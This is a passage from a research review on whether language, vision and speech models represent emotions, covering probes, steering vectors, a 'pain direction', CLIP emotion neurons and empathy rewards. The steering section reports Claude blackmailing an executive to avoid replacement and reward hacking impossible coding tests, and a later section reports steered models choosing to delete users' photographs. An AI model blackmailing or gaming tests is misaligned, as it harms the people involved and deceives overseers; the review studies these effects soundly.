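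Removing layers had a larger effect on the scenes. In the smallest instruction-tuned model, removing the attention component from a single layer cut accuracy by more than 20% for only 1 of the 16 layers when the text contained emotion words, but for 12 when it didn't. In the largest models, hardly any single layer mattered for either kind of text. Keeman attributes this to emotion words offering a short route to the answer, while a situation requires the network to combine information over many layers. The results fit the idea of a shortcut well, although a task that a small model can barely do is also easier to disrupt.

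All of these results come from scenes written by one clinical psychologist, and no independent readers confirmed which emotion each scene conveys. Every prompt also asked the model to name an emotion, so the experiments show that a network can infer an emotion when asked, but not that it does so whenever it processes text.

### Broad and fine distinctions

Even a network that infers emotions from situations might distinguish only good emotions from bad ones. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, studied this with 36,308 Reddit comments that people had labelled with one of 27 emotions or as neutral. They recorded the activations of seven open models and grouped the activations by similarity, without using the labels.

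In every model, the clearest division was into two groups, which matched positive and negative emotion with 78% to 84% accuracy. It took 13 to 17 groups to match the 28 labels nearly as well as possible, but only 2 to 4 to match a simpler division into positive, negative, ambiguous and neutral. In every model, fear and nervousness were one of the three pairs of labels that most often fell into the same groups. Grief and sadness were also close.

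Linear probes could still recover much of the information about the 28 emotion labels from the models' activations, and the average activations for the different emotions varied along roughly 8 to 12 dimensions. But the models were poor at naming the emotions. When asked about the comment "Btw–I love your flair!", which was labeled "love", one model answered "Positive Emotional State". A vague answer like this is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks the more specific information.

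Some overlap is reasonable, because people's judgments of these comments also fall into broad groups. Text prediction would probably encourage it too, since the difference between good and bad news affects far more of the following words than the difference between fear and nervousness. But many Reddit comments contain emotion words, so the study can't show whether the finer distinctions would remain under Keeman's rule.

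### Changing one detail

Another way to control for topic and writing style is to change only the part of a text that conveys the emotion. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) compared messages such as "I just got accepted into my dream PhD program today" with the same message about a rejection and a neutral one about receiving an email. For each, Venkatesh measured whether the model's next word was more likely to be one like "congratulations" and "wonderful" or one like "okay" and "sorry".

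In three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, good news pushed the model towards the first kind of word and bad news towards the second, relative to the neutral message, in 69%, 80% and 85% of cases. Random differences would produce this pattern about a quarter of the time. A model that responded only to the topic would lean the same way for both kinds of news, so these models respond to more than the topic. But they may still be using the most obvious shortcut, which is to react to individual positive or negative words. "Rejected" is negative in almost any context, and Venkatesh suggests that this is why bad news seemed to affect the earlier layers most.

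Sofroniew and colleagues avoid this problem by giving Claude prompts about Tylenol in which only the dose changes, from a safe 1,000 milligrams to a dangerous 8,000. Claude's emotion vectors responded differently as the dose changed, which a list of emotional words could not do. To produce that difference, Claude had to combine the number with the drug and with what it has learned about overdoses.

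It is less clear what the vectors represented, because a higher dose increases the danger, the fear an informed person would feel, and the need for a worried reply. To separate these, researchers could write about a man who has taken 8,000 milligrams but misread the label and thinks he took 1,000. He is in danger but, as far as he knows, has no reason to be afraid. A network that tracks his emotional state should predict that he goes calmly to bed, even if its activations also represent the danger.

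### Emotions that nobody expresses

The man with the misread label feels an emotion that doesn't fit his actual situation. The student who smiles after a bad result isn't expressing the emotion they feel. Sofroniew and colleagues had cases like the student's in mind when they trained the probe that did well on artificial dialogues but detected little emotion in ordinary documents.

The probe's scores on the different kinds of dialogue give a further reason for doubt.

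| What the speaker does | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion naturally | 71.3% |
| Hides the emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Writes a story | 76.0% |
| Discusses other people | 82.6% |

The probe did better when speakers hid their emotions than when they expressed them, and best when they discussed someone else. This would be strange if the probe inferred emotions from what people say, but it makes more sense if, as the researchers suspect, the probe had learned peculiarities of the dialogues. The model that wrote them was given the intended emotion, and might have had an angry character discuss unfair people and a sad one discuss lonely people. Each dialogue also had a preamble describing the character's emotional state. If Claude could attend to that preamble while the researchers recorded its activations, the probe only had to detect an emotion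 that the text had already described.

A more convincing test would leave the emotion to be inferred and vary it separately from the expression. For example, the student could smile at her rival in every version of a scene, after a good result in half of them and a bad result in the other half. Another set of versions could repeat this with a frown. If the network represents the emotion, a probe trained on some of these scenes should also work on a man who jokes with his colleagues after losing his job. The network should also make different predictions about what each person does once alone, depending on the emotion.

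### Changing the activations

Sofroniew and colleagues also used steering to see how emotion vectors affect Claude's choices.

Researchers asked Claude to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities and turned the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score lower (−0.74). The researchers then added vectors while Claude read the descriptions of half of the activities. "Blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half of its comparisons would then win about 77% of them with "blissful" added, or 15% with "hostile".

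Across 35 emotion vectors, the effect of adding a vector on Claude's choices closely followed the vector's original correlation with Claude's preferences (*r* = 0.85), so steering probably didn't just disrupt the choices. But adding the "blissful" vector to an activity's description may work like adding the word "delightful", which would change how attractive the activity seems without representing anyone's emotional state.

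The effects on longer tasks are harder to explain this way. In one test, Claude plays an email assistant that learns that a company's technology chief is about to replace it and is having an affair. An early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to blackmail him 22% of the time. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting it lowered it to 0%. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect.

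Moderate anger increased blackmail, but strong anger reduced it, because Claude told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and Claude expressed fewer moral doubts. Adding either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail. A single scale from pleasant to unpleasant can't explain this pattern, and much of it resembles what we would expect of people in these states.

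The researchers also gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. Claude could admit this or reward hack, which means passing the tests without solving the task. Across seven tasks, Claude reward hacked about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly reduced the "desperate" vector and about 70% of the time when they strongly increased it. In one task, Claude had to add up lists of numbers faster than was realistic. It cheated 30% of the time without steering, and every time when the researchers slightly increased the vector. It did so by using a formula that works only for evenly spaced numbers, after checking just ten numbers.

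When the researchers increased desperation, Claude's reasoning stayed composed as it cheated and contained no clear sign of emotion. When they reduced calm instead, it cheated while writing things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." A vector that only made desperate words more likely should have changed the wording before it changed the decision. In this example, the "desperate" vector changed the decision without making the wording clearly emotional, so it must affect more than expression. This result comes closer than any from probes alone to meeting the third condition for a representation, which concerns effects on behaviour.

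### Influence and necessity

A strong steering effect doesn't show that training required the network to represent the emotion. Suppose every angry customer in the helpline's records had written "furious", so that a network could reach the best possible score from the word alone. Adding its activations for "furious" to those for a calm customer's message would still raise the predicted chance of cancelling from 10% towards 80%.

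Steering can also push activations to values that no text would produce, and a network's reaction to these may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Removing a vector is more informative. If a network predicts ordinary text worse without its grief vector, it normally relies on that vector. But another network might predict the same text equally well without a separate vector for grief. To learn what an objective requires, researchers have to compare networks trained on different data or objectives and see which ones can perform well without information about grief.

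### The pain direction

*The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026) shows how much the interpretation of a vector can change as researchers add controls. The team looked for a direction that represents pain in 25 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They defined pain broadly, to include grief, humiliation and repeated failure, and left open whether the models feel anything.

Researchers wrote 200 sentences, half of them about pain. The other half were controls. Some shared something with pain, such as fear, anger, a bad event or a bodily sensation that doesn't hurt, and the rest were neutral. Subtracting the average activations for the controls from the average for the pain sentences should remove what they have in common. The resulting direction separated pain sentences from controls well in every model. Sentences about injuries that explicitly didn't hurt scored lower than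 pain sentences but higher than the other controls, so the direction also responds somewhat to injury.

The controls partly determined how distinct pain appeared. With this method, the pain direction had a similarity of only 0.21 to the direction for negative emotion, where 1 means identical. When Tagliabue and colleagues compared each category with neutral sentences alone, the similarity was 0.77. Pain and other negative emotions evidently share a large component, which the first method subtracted. The rest of the pain direction may still be specific to pain, but the low similarity isn't independent evidence of this, because the subtraction itself reduced it.

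They then tested whether the direction distinguishes harm to the model from harm to the user. In some of their 420 conversations, the user insulted the model, rejected its work or threatened to shut it down. In others, the user was grieving, ill or in crisis. Conversations scored 0.43 standard deviations above average on the pain direction when the model was the target, and 0.60 below average when the user was suffering. Those about a user's physical pain, such as a broken arm, scored lowest, below casual conversation. The fear direction showed the opposite pattern, scoring higher when the user was suffering than when the model was the target.

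This contrast could come from the content, because insults differ from bereavements in more than their target. To test this, the researchers rewrote some conversations so that "You're an idiot" became "I'm an idiot". Activation along the pain direction fell in 22 to 24 of the 25 models, depending on the kind of insult. It lost only about half of its rise above neutral conversations, so both the target and the content matter. The researchers measured activations just before the model replied, so the direction may represent the pain of whoever speaks next, like the speaker-based emotion vectors in Claude.

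In an independent test, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) found the contrast in some early and middle layers, most clearly in a model with 32 billion parameters, but found evidence against it in the late layers.

One experiment borrowed an idea from research on animals. Lame chickens will select a painkiller when they can, which is evidence that they are in pain. Tagliabue and colleagues fine-tuned three models to stop denying that they have feelings, then added the pain vector and offered them a button described as relieving their pain, and sometimes as also harming the user. The steered models often pressed the button even when its description said that it would delete photographs of the user's children.

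Further controls ruled out the explanation that the model was seeking relief. When a button only deleted the photographs, the 32-billion-parameter model chose it 75% of the time under the pain vector. When the button also promised relief, the model chose it 55% of the time. When relief had no drawback and the alternative did nothing, the steered model chose relief 56% of the time, compared with 86% for the unsteered model. The latest version of the paper concludes that the vector disrupts the model's avoidance of harm.

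The disruption was fairly specific to the pain vector. Offered a choice between deleting the photographs and turning on a desk lamp, the model deleted them 83% of the time under the pain vector, 10% under a sadness vector, 7% under a fear vector and never without steering. Ferrara found a similar difference between pain and sadness. When asked which button was better to press and then which was worse, the model named the harmful button both times on 52% of prompts, so it didn't simply prefer harm. At half the steering strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on the order of the buttons.

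The direction also had no such effect when it became active without steering. In 140 conversations where the user insulted, dismissed or gaslit the model, it never chose the button that only deleted photographs. That option is extreme, so a less harmful one might have shown an effect. Still, researchers can find a vector that is readable in natural conversations and changes behaviour when they add it, but doesn't cause that behaviour in those conversations.

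The name "pain" is also doubtful, because models steered with this vector mostly write about being worthless or a failure and rarely mention bodily pain. Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the vector might correspond to the helplessness that animals show when they can't escape pain, since helpless animals also fail to seek relief. This is possible, but they proposed it after the relief test had failed, so it needs a separate test.

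Asking a model about its state doesn't help, because its answers can omit information that its activations contain and that affects its choices. When Ferrara added the pain vector at about the original strength and kept it active while the models answered questions about their state, they named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. Yet just before the answer, a probe could distinguish pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, and small models quickly learned to report the difference after fine-tuning.

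### Is a representation enough for an emotion?

The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, argue that results like those from Claude still fall short of emotion. In their account, an emotion helps a person interpret a situation and then reorganises how they respond. A frightened person's attention narrows, they decide faster, and they become motivated to escape. These changes happen together and last for a while. Goldenberg and Gross think Claude partly does the interpreting but find no such reorganisation, and they describe it as having "learned to represent emotional concepts".

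With that description, they concede most of what matters for the difference between representing an emotion and imitating it. A novelist can work out that a character is terrified, and write what she does next, without becoming terrified. They mainly dispute the stronger claim by Sofroniew and colleagues that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour modelled on those of people with emotions.

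They also object to treating one consistent vector as one emotion, because brain imaging has not found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion. However, each vector in Claude is an average over more than a thousand stories, so it would look consistent even if individual cases varied a great deal. This consistency is therefore weak evidence either for distinct emotional states or against a flexible process of interpretation. The Tylenol result shows that a vector's activity can depend on how several facts combine, as we would expect from appraisal theories.

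The argument about reorganisation is stronger. Goldenberg and Gross point out that a network performs the same fixed sequence of operations for every word, and that emotion vectors influence its output in the same way as any other information in the text. The first point is not conclusive, because the amount that a transformer draws on each earlier word depends on its activations, so a fear vector could in principle make it concentrate on threats. The model could also make faster decisions by writing fewer words of reasoning before it chooses. Keeman compared attention for texts with and without emotion words and found the same pattern, but both sets were emotional and the measurement was at the point of answering, so this is weak evidence about whether fear narrows attention.

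There is more evidence about motivation. Goldenberg and Gross list the type and likelihood of responses among the changes that would persuade them. In the blackmail and programming tests, adding the "desperate" vector changed both. But those changes occurred while researchers were adding the vector, whereas an emotion should have effects that outlast its cause.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tested whether steering has lasting effects. A model first wrote short passages, without steering, about two imaginary places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". The researchers then ran the same passages through the model again, adding a positive or negative vector only during the parts about one place. They then turned the steering off, and the model chose where to continue. The visible text was the same in every condition, so any difference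 had to come from the stored values that a transformer retrieves from earlier text.

Positive steering made the model more likely to choose that place and negative steering made it less likely, in proportion to the strength of the steering. Random vectors had much smaller effects. The result was robust in five of seven models. Emotion-related activations can therefore affect a later decision without showing in the text.

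The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and it also changed the model's predictions about which place someone new to both would choose. The model seems to have stored the places as good or bad, as a reader might remember that a house in a story was frightening. This is a lasting emotional association with the places, but not a lasting mood that changes how the model handles everything else.

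In a separate experiment, Berg and Kaiser gave one model tools for changing its own steering. It regularly removed negative steering, and did so more often when the steering was stronger. It also removed negative steering more often than random vectors. It did not add positive steering more often than it did with no initial steering. The pain vector failed to produce attempts to remove a negative state, which suggests that the choice of vector, model or task matters a good deal.

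Goldenberg and Gross are right that nobody has shown an emotion vector changing attention, speed and motivation together over a whole episode. But the evidence for effects on choice is stronger than they allow, and some of these effects persist after steering stops. Researchers could look for the remaining effects by steering a model towards fear early in a long task and measuring whether it draws more on threatening passages, reasons for less time before acting, and keeps doing both after the vector is removed.

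## Learning from images, video and speech

A photograph of a large spider on a pillow makes most people uneasy. A network trained to name objects is rewarded for answering "spider" but not for predicting the unease. Its activations can still help researchers predict how people will feel about the picture, because most people feel much the same about spiders. Claude had been trained on an enormous amount of text about emotions before researchers looked for emotion vectors in it, whereas many networks that learn from pictures or sound are trained without text, on objectives that don't mention emotion.

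### What four objectives ask for

In object classification, the network receives a photograph and assigns a probability to each category on a fixed list. The standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories. If a photograph shows a grieving widow holding a teapot and the label is "teapot", information about her, including her grief, can't reduce the network's loss once it has recognised the teapot.

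Self-supervised learning uses no labels. In SimCLR, a common version, the training program makes two altered copies of each photograph, for instance by cropping them differently and changing the colours. The network must produce similar activations for the two copies and different activations for other photographs. The widow's expression could help the network match the copies, but the wallpaper in the photograph could also help. Both copies show the same instant, so the network never has to predict what she does next.

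CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, trains an image network and a text network on captioned images. Training pushes each image's output towards that of its own caption and away from those of the other captions in the batch. Suppose a photograph shows a woman in tears at her graduation, and its caption mentions the tears. Her gown is enough to identify the right caption if the others describe lorries and soup. But if one of the others describes a woman laughing at her graduation, the gown leaves a 50% chance for each of the two. That gives a loss of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and the network can remove nearly all of it by using her expression.

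People who caption their own photographs may also mention feelings that don't show. The student who smiled at her rival might caption the picture "worst day of the year". Her sadness helps the network match the picture to the caption only if something in the picture reveals it, such as the exam paper in her hand.

Speech networks often learn by predicting short hidden stretches of a recording from the sound on either side. If a voice is loud and high before and after a hidden stretch, it was probably loud and high during it too, so the network can often predict loudness and pitch without representing whether the speaker was angry or calling a dog.

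### Predicting how pictures make people feel

None of the three image objectives requires much information about emotion, except when captions differ mainly in emotion. *The perceptual primacy of feeling* (Conwell, Graham and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of this information vision networks learn anyway. The researchers collected 180 networks, most of them "affectless", meaning nobody had trained them on emotional data. They fitted a linear formula to predict ratings from each layer's activations, and tested it on photographs left out of the fitting. The main set had 900 photographs rated for valence, arousal and beauty. A second set, which included art and faces, had only beauty ratings.

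The paper reports its results as a share of the variance that any model could explain, given how much the raters disagreed. This share is the squared correlation between predicted and actual ratings, divided by the squared reliability of the ratings. For beauty in the main set, the average object-classification network had a correlation of 0.746 and the reliability was 0.989, so the share is 0.746² / 0.989², or about 57%. It was 51% for arousal and 45% for valence. The paper's subtitle refers to "a majority of variance", which is true of the average over all the ratings (54%) but not of valence.

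The best network of each type did considerably better:

| Training objective | Training data of the best network | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Object classification | 14 million labelled images | 73% |
| Self-supervised learning | 1 billion images | 69% |
| Matching images to captions | 400 million pairs | 87% |

The difference between the first two rows was not statistically significant. Among networks trained on the ordinary ImageNet photographs, the average correlation with the ratings was 0.685 for those that learned from labels and 0.688 for those that didn't. Good predictions therefore didn't require labels such as "spider" and "wedding dress", although self-supervised networks may learn similar categories on their own. They did require learning, since all 72 trained object-classification networks predicted the ratings better than untrained copies of themselves,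 usually by a wide margin.

A comparison of 24 networks isolates the effect of the objective better, because all of them had the same architecture and learned from the same 4.5 million indoor scenes. Each was trained on a different task, such as detecting edges or estimating depth. The networks trained to classify objects or scenes predicted people's ratings best. But all 24 did substantially worse than networks of the same architecture trained on more varied photographs, so the training pictures also matter a great deal.

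CLIP's 87% may not be due to language alone, because CLIP was also trained on far more pictures than the ImageNet networks. Conwell and colleagues therefore compared a family of networks all trained on the same 15 million images. Training on captions instead of altered copies of the images added 4 to 5 percentage points in the small and large versions and made no reliable difference in the medium one. Using both objectives together added another 12 points in the large version, and OpenAI's largest CLIP scored 12 points higher than that. Most of CLIP's advantage therefore can't be credited to captions alone. Some of the gain from captions may come from ones like "a picture of a beautiful sunset", which describe how someone felt about the image.

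### Why good predictions are not enough

The ratings record how viewers felt, which can be the opposite of what anyone in the picture feels. A photograph of a man laughing as he kicks a dog would get a very low valence rating, and a network could help predict that rating without any information about his amusement.

The activations don't have to represent the viewers' feelings either. Suppose a network has one pattern for puppies and another for open wounds. A formula that adds points for the first and subtracts them for the second will predict valence fairly well. The link between wounds and distress is then in the formula, which the researchers fitted to people's ratings, and the network has only recognised a wound. Conwell and colleagues call what the networks learned "statistical proxies of affect", which seems right.

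*Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics* (2024) calls the logic of such experiments "representational sufficiency". If a linear formula predicts beauty ratings accurately, then people's judgments may require little more than a simple step on top of ordinary vision. This conclusion is about people and doesn't depend on whether the network uses the information.

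Two results also count against a general representation of emotion. In the main set, predictions were best for landscapes (a correlation of 0.756) and worst for pictures of people (0.608), and disagreement among the raters doesn't fully account for this. If the networks tracked emotional states, we would expect that to help most with pictures of people. The formulas also transferred poorly between kinds of picture, though a general representation should hold across different cues. A formula fitted to the beauty of landscapes had an average correlation of 0.31 with beauty ratings across the categories of the main set, and one fitted to the beauty of faces had a correlation of only 0.06.

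### Emotion neurons in CLIP

Goh, Olah and colleagues found something closer to a representation in CLIP. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), they examined single neurons near the end of its image network by looking at the pictures that activated each one most and generating images to activate it further. Dozens of the neurons corresponded to emotions. One responded both to smiles and to pictures of the word "joy". Another responded to surprised faces, even when most of the face was covered, and to the written slang "OMG!". Emotion neurons also responded to body language, drawings and animals.

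A person detector in an older object-classification network responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text. Goh and colleagues attribute the difference from CLIP to the captions CLIP was trained on. A small change in someone's expression can change what a picture means, so detecting it helps a network match pictures with captions. An earlier version of CLIP, which predicted captions as running text instead of matching them, seemed to have similar features. This suggests that the captions mattered more than how the network learned from them.

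The neurons combine many cues, which makes them more general than a scowl detector. But those cues include written words, and CLIP could give them far too much weight. When the researchers wrote "iPod" eight times across a photograph of a meerkat, the network classified it as an iPod with 95.5% confidence. Writing "joy" across a photograph of a funeral might well mislead it in a similar way. Goh and colleagues note that the neurons respond to cues associated with an emotion, and that these cues need not match what anyone in the picture feels.

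Their work mostly established what activates the neurons. Later researchers focused more on changing activations. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) broke CLIP's activations into simpler features and found that changing 10% to 15% of the features in the deeper layers could strongly affect the output, although the study was not about emotion.

### The same emotion in stories and faces

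In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested emotion directly in three open models that take in images and text. They extracted vectors for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, once from stories and once from pictures, using much the same method as the study of Claude. The pictures included real faces, artificial portraits and artificial scenes meant to evoke each emotion.

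Within one model, the story vector and the picture vector for the same emotion pointed in only slightly similar directions (a similarity of 0.15 to 0.31), but they had similar effects when added to Qwen3-VL's activations for photographs of faces. Picture vectors raised the log probability of the matching emotion word by 4.96 on average (multiplying the probability by about 140) and made the other five emotions less likely. Story vectors worked about as well, while random vectors had almost no effect. In another test, steering changed the model's answer about the emotion in 47% of photographs and its answer about the person's gender in 2%.

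The models also appear to use these vectors when they aren't being steered. Xing and colleagues found that removing all six from the activations impaired emotion recognition far more than removing six random directions. This goes well beyond predicting ratings with a fitted formula, because the information holds across words and pictures and affects the models' answers.

Adding the vector mostly affects how the models name expressions, though, and a vector that only made the word "angry" more likely would pass much of the test. Adding anger or fear also made the models more likely to judge a face dangerous. This is harder to explain by word likelihood alone, but "angry" and "dangerous" often appear together in text too.

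The experiments also can't show that learning from images produced the vectors. These models usually attach an image network to a language model that has already learned about emotions from text, so training may mainly have taught the image network to activate representations the language model already had. Changing the source of the stories or pictures altered the relationships among the six vectors more than changing the model did. With one collection of faces, disgust moved closer to happiness and fear closer to anger.

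### Tone of voice in speech networks

The gap-filling objective for speech comes in several versions. In wav2vec 2.0, the network must pick the correct representation of the hidden sound from a set that includes wrong ones. In HuBERT, the training program first sorts slices of sound into groups, and the network predicts the group for each hidden slice. The first groups come from a standard description of the sound's spectrum that contains little information about pitch. A second HuBERT network is then trained from scratch to predict groups based on the first network's middle layer. WavLM adds noise or other voices to the recording, so the network also has to separate the speaker from the background.

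In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on 960 hours of speech and used probes to track what each model's 12 layers contained. They tested pitch and stress, which are part of what people hear as tone of voice, but they didn't test emotion.

Throughout training, probes predicted a voice's absolute pitch best from the first layer. By the end, R² was about 0.9 in the lowest layers and around 0.7 in the middle ones. Pitch relative to the speaker's normal range is more useful for recognising emotion, since a man with a deep voice may be shouting at a pitch that would be calm for someone else. Information about relative pitch was spread across all the layers and was slightly clearer in the middle ones, where probes scored up to 0.86, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.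 Stress within words was also clearest in the middle layers. In wav2vec 2.0, the probe score fell from 0.88 at layer 8 to 0.64 in the top two layers, a drop that Tanibata and colleagues attribute to those layers specialising in the training objective.

The objective had a much larger effect on speech sounds such as "b" and "s" than on pitch. Probes identified these sounds poorly at the start (a score of 0.18) and well by the end (0.83 in wav2vec 2.0 and 0.76 in HuBERT). For the same amount of training, probes identified them best in the fifth layer with HuBERT's first set of groups and in the ninth with its second. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) found a similar effect in networks trained on Dutch. The final layers of wav2vec 2.0 and the first HuBERT lost information about words and grammar, but those of the second HuBERT,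 whose targets already contained such information, kept it.

For relative pitch, by contrast, the probes already scored about 0.74 after 100 training steps, when the networks had learned almost nothing. Pitch is present in the recording, and the early layers pass it on. So when a probe can read tone of voice from a trained speech network, that is weak evidence that gap-filling required the network to represent it. The evidence is especially weak for HuBERT, whose first targets barely depended on pitch.

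Information about speaking style seems to weaken in the upper layers, as information about the speaker's identity does. *INSPIRE* (2026) used activations from HuBERT and WavLM to search for recordings. Searches by speaker worked best with the lower and middle layers and got worse further up, and searches in a collection of expressive speech showed a similar pattern with lower scores. Using only the last layer may therefore lose much of the tone. WavLM does well on standard emotion-recognition tests, but the classifiers in these tests learn from labels which parts of its activations go with "angry" or "sad". They can also use shortcuts in the labelled speech.

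As with text, predicting further ahead would require representing more about emotion. If the network had to predict how a speaker will sound ten minutes after a quarrel, it would help to represent whether she is still angry.

### The odd-one-out study

Models trained on both pictures and text can also rate how a picture would make people feel. *Artificial intelligence can emulate human normative judgments on emotional visual scenes* (Romeo and Testolin, 2025) found that such models' ratings correlated well with people's, although nobody had trained the models specifically to do this. But a model that answers "fear, 6 out of 7" may only be imitating how people talk about similar pictures.

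In *Multimodal large language models converge on the human-like geometry of abstract emotion* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, December 2026), Du, Lu and colleagues had two models compare short video clips instead of rating them. The 2,180 clips were chosen to evoke many different emotions. One model watched the clips, and a language-only model read descriptions of them. In each trial, a model chose which of three clips differed most from the other two in emotional effect. Together the models made over 12 million choices.

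From these choices, the researchers calculated a position for every clip on 30 dimensions, separately for each model. They stopped at 30 because further dimensions hardly improved the predictions. If *x*ᵢ is the list of 30 numbers for clip *i*, the probability that a model treats clips *i* and *j* as the similar pair, and clip *k* as the odd one out, is

exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) / [exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ) + exp(*x*ᵢ · *x*ₖ) + exp(*x*ⱼ · *x*ₖ)]

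For example, if two frightening clips have a product of 2 with each other and each has a product of 0 with a clip of a kitten, the kitten has a 79% probability of being the odd one out. The fitting procedure adjusts the positions until they predict the actual choices as well as possible.

Many of the resulting dimensions matched emotion categories that people had used for the same clips, others matched scales such as valence, and some mixed the two. The team also collected about 30,000 choices from 100 people to compare with the models' choices. This improved on their earlier preprint, *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* (Du, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which had simulated the human choices from existing ratings.

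They then compared the map with brain scans of five people who had watched the clips. In each small brain region, they checked whether clips that were close together on the map also produced similar activity. In regions involved in understanding other people, such as the temporoparietal junction, the map from the model given the clips predicted activity at least as well as people's ratings did. It also predicted activity better than measures of the objects, motion and general meaning in the clips, though how much better depended on the region.

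Xinhua's *Researchers find multimodal large language models spontaneously form human-like "emotion maps"* (2026) reported that the models form these maps through similarity judgments. But the models had finished training before the study began, and the judgments didn't change them. The fitting procedure used a similarity objective, but it could only recover structure already in the models' choices. If the models had chosen by the colour of the clips, it would have produced a map of colours.

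The prompt in the 2025 preprint also directed the models towards emotion. It told them to act as experts in analysing emotions, describe the response that each clip evoked, and then choose the clip with a noticeably different one. The researchers supplied no list of emotions, but a model could write "fear", "fear" and "amusement" and pick the third clip, so the method doesn't rule out the possibility that models are repeating familiar labels. The map is built from the models' answers, so it can't show which activations produced them.

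Du and colleagues also argued in the preprint that learning from visual data brings a model closer to the brain, because the model given the clips matched the scans better than the one given written descriptions. But the models also differed in size and in how much information they received. Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, was given the videos, while Llama 3.1, with 70 billion, was given one randomly chosen description of each. A description may leave out the detail that viewers reacted to, so the gap could come from the test inputs rather than the models' training. Llama did slightly better on another measure, with the correct human emotion category among the three nearest on the map for 72% of clips, compared with 70% for Qwen2-VL.

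In one demonstration, the researchers changed a clip's value on one dimension and had a separate video generator redraw the clip to match. When they raised a dimension associated with fear and low safety, the generator turned a peaceful campfire into a vehicle leaping through flames, which confirms that the dimension is associated with visible danger. Testing whether Qwen2-VL itself relies on anything like this dimension would require changing the model's own activations, as Xing and colleagues did with faces.

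## Rewarding success with people

Emotion labels, captions and the next word of a novel all exist before training begins, and the network has to match them. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, something responds, and training makes the actions that got good responses more likely. If a person is responding, a chatbot might do better by working out how that person feels, whether or not the person shows it. How much this helps depends on what developers count as a good response.

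### From a score to a change in the model

In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model writes several replies to the same message, and a scoring program gives each one a reward, *r*. The training program then calculates each reply's advantage:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

For rewards of 20, 40, 60 and 80, the mean is 50 and the standard deviation about 22, so the best reply has an advantage of 1.3 and the worst −1.3. Training makes the replies with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to supply a correct reply. But if all four replies earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. A hidden emotion can therefore affect training only when the model's replies happen to differ in how well they suit it.

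### What a stock reply can earn

Suppose a man asks a chatbot for help with an email and mentions that his father had an operation yesterday. The chatbot asks how he is, and he writes "I'm fine". Suppose also that 30% of people who write this in such a conversation are hiding distress and the rest are fine. The chatbot can offer stock sympathy ("That sounds hard, I'm here for you") or ask a specific question about the operation. The table gives invented scores out of 100 for two possible rewards: his immediate rating of the reply, and his verdict a week later on whether the conversation helped.

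| Reply | Rating now, if distressed | Rating now, if fine | Verdict later, if distressed | Verdict later, if fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sympathy | 80 | 80 | 30 | 80 |
| Specific question | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |

If the reward is the immediate rating, stock sympathy is the better reply to everyone, so a model that always uses it gets the highest possible average. If the reward is the later verdict, always offering sympathy averages 65 and always asking averages 63. A model that could tell the two groups apart would average 77.

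If *r*(*a*, *x*) is the expected reward for reply *a* in conversation *x*, the gain from adapting is

average over *x* of [max over *a* of *r*(*a*, *x*)] − max over *a* of [average over *x* of *r*(*a*, *x*)]

Here the gain is 12 points if the conversations reveal who is distressed, and zero if they contain no clue. Like the extra loss from ignoring an emotion when predicting text, the gain disappears if the emotion makes no difference to the best choice. A positive gain shows that one fixed reply isn't enough, but a rule such as "ask whenever someone mentions a hospital" might be. A chatbot can also ask everyone a question and use the answers to tell the two groups apart, though it then has to interpret them.

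If another program judges the reply's empathy, the man's state can affect the reward only through the text, as with annotators' labels. A judge that takes "I'm fine" literally will give stock sympathy the top score. If it instead treats the operation as a sign of possible distress, it rewards the model for doing the same, even when the man is fine. With a simulated user, however, developers can write a profile in which the man is distressed and hiding it, so the reward can depend on information the model was never given.

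### Judges of empathy

*PERM* (2026) tries to make a judge's score harder to earn with kind words alone. The model first writes an analysis of the person's situation and emotional state, then a reply. The reward is the harmonic mean of three scores for the analysis, the empathy the reply expresses, and whether the person would feel understood. If the scores are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, the harmonic mean is 0.42, while the ordinary average is 0.67, so a warm reply can't make up for a poor analysis. But the judge estimates the person's reaction instead of observing it. An analysis that describes the man as putting on a brave face might score well even if he isn't.

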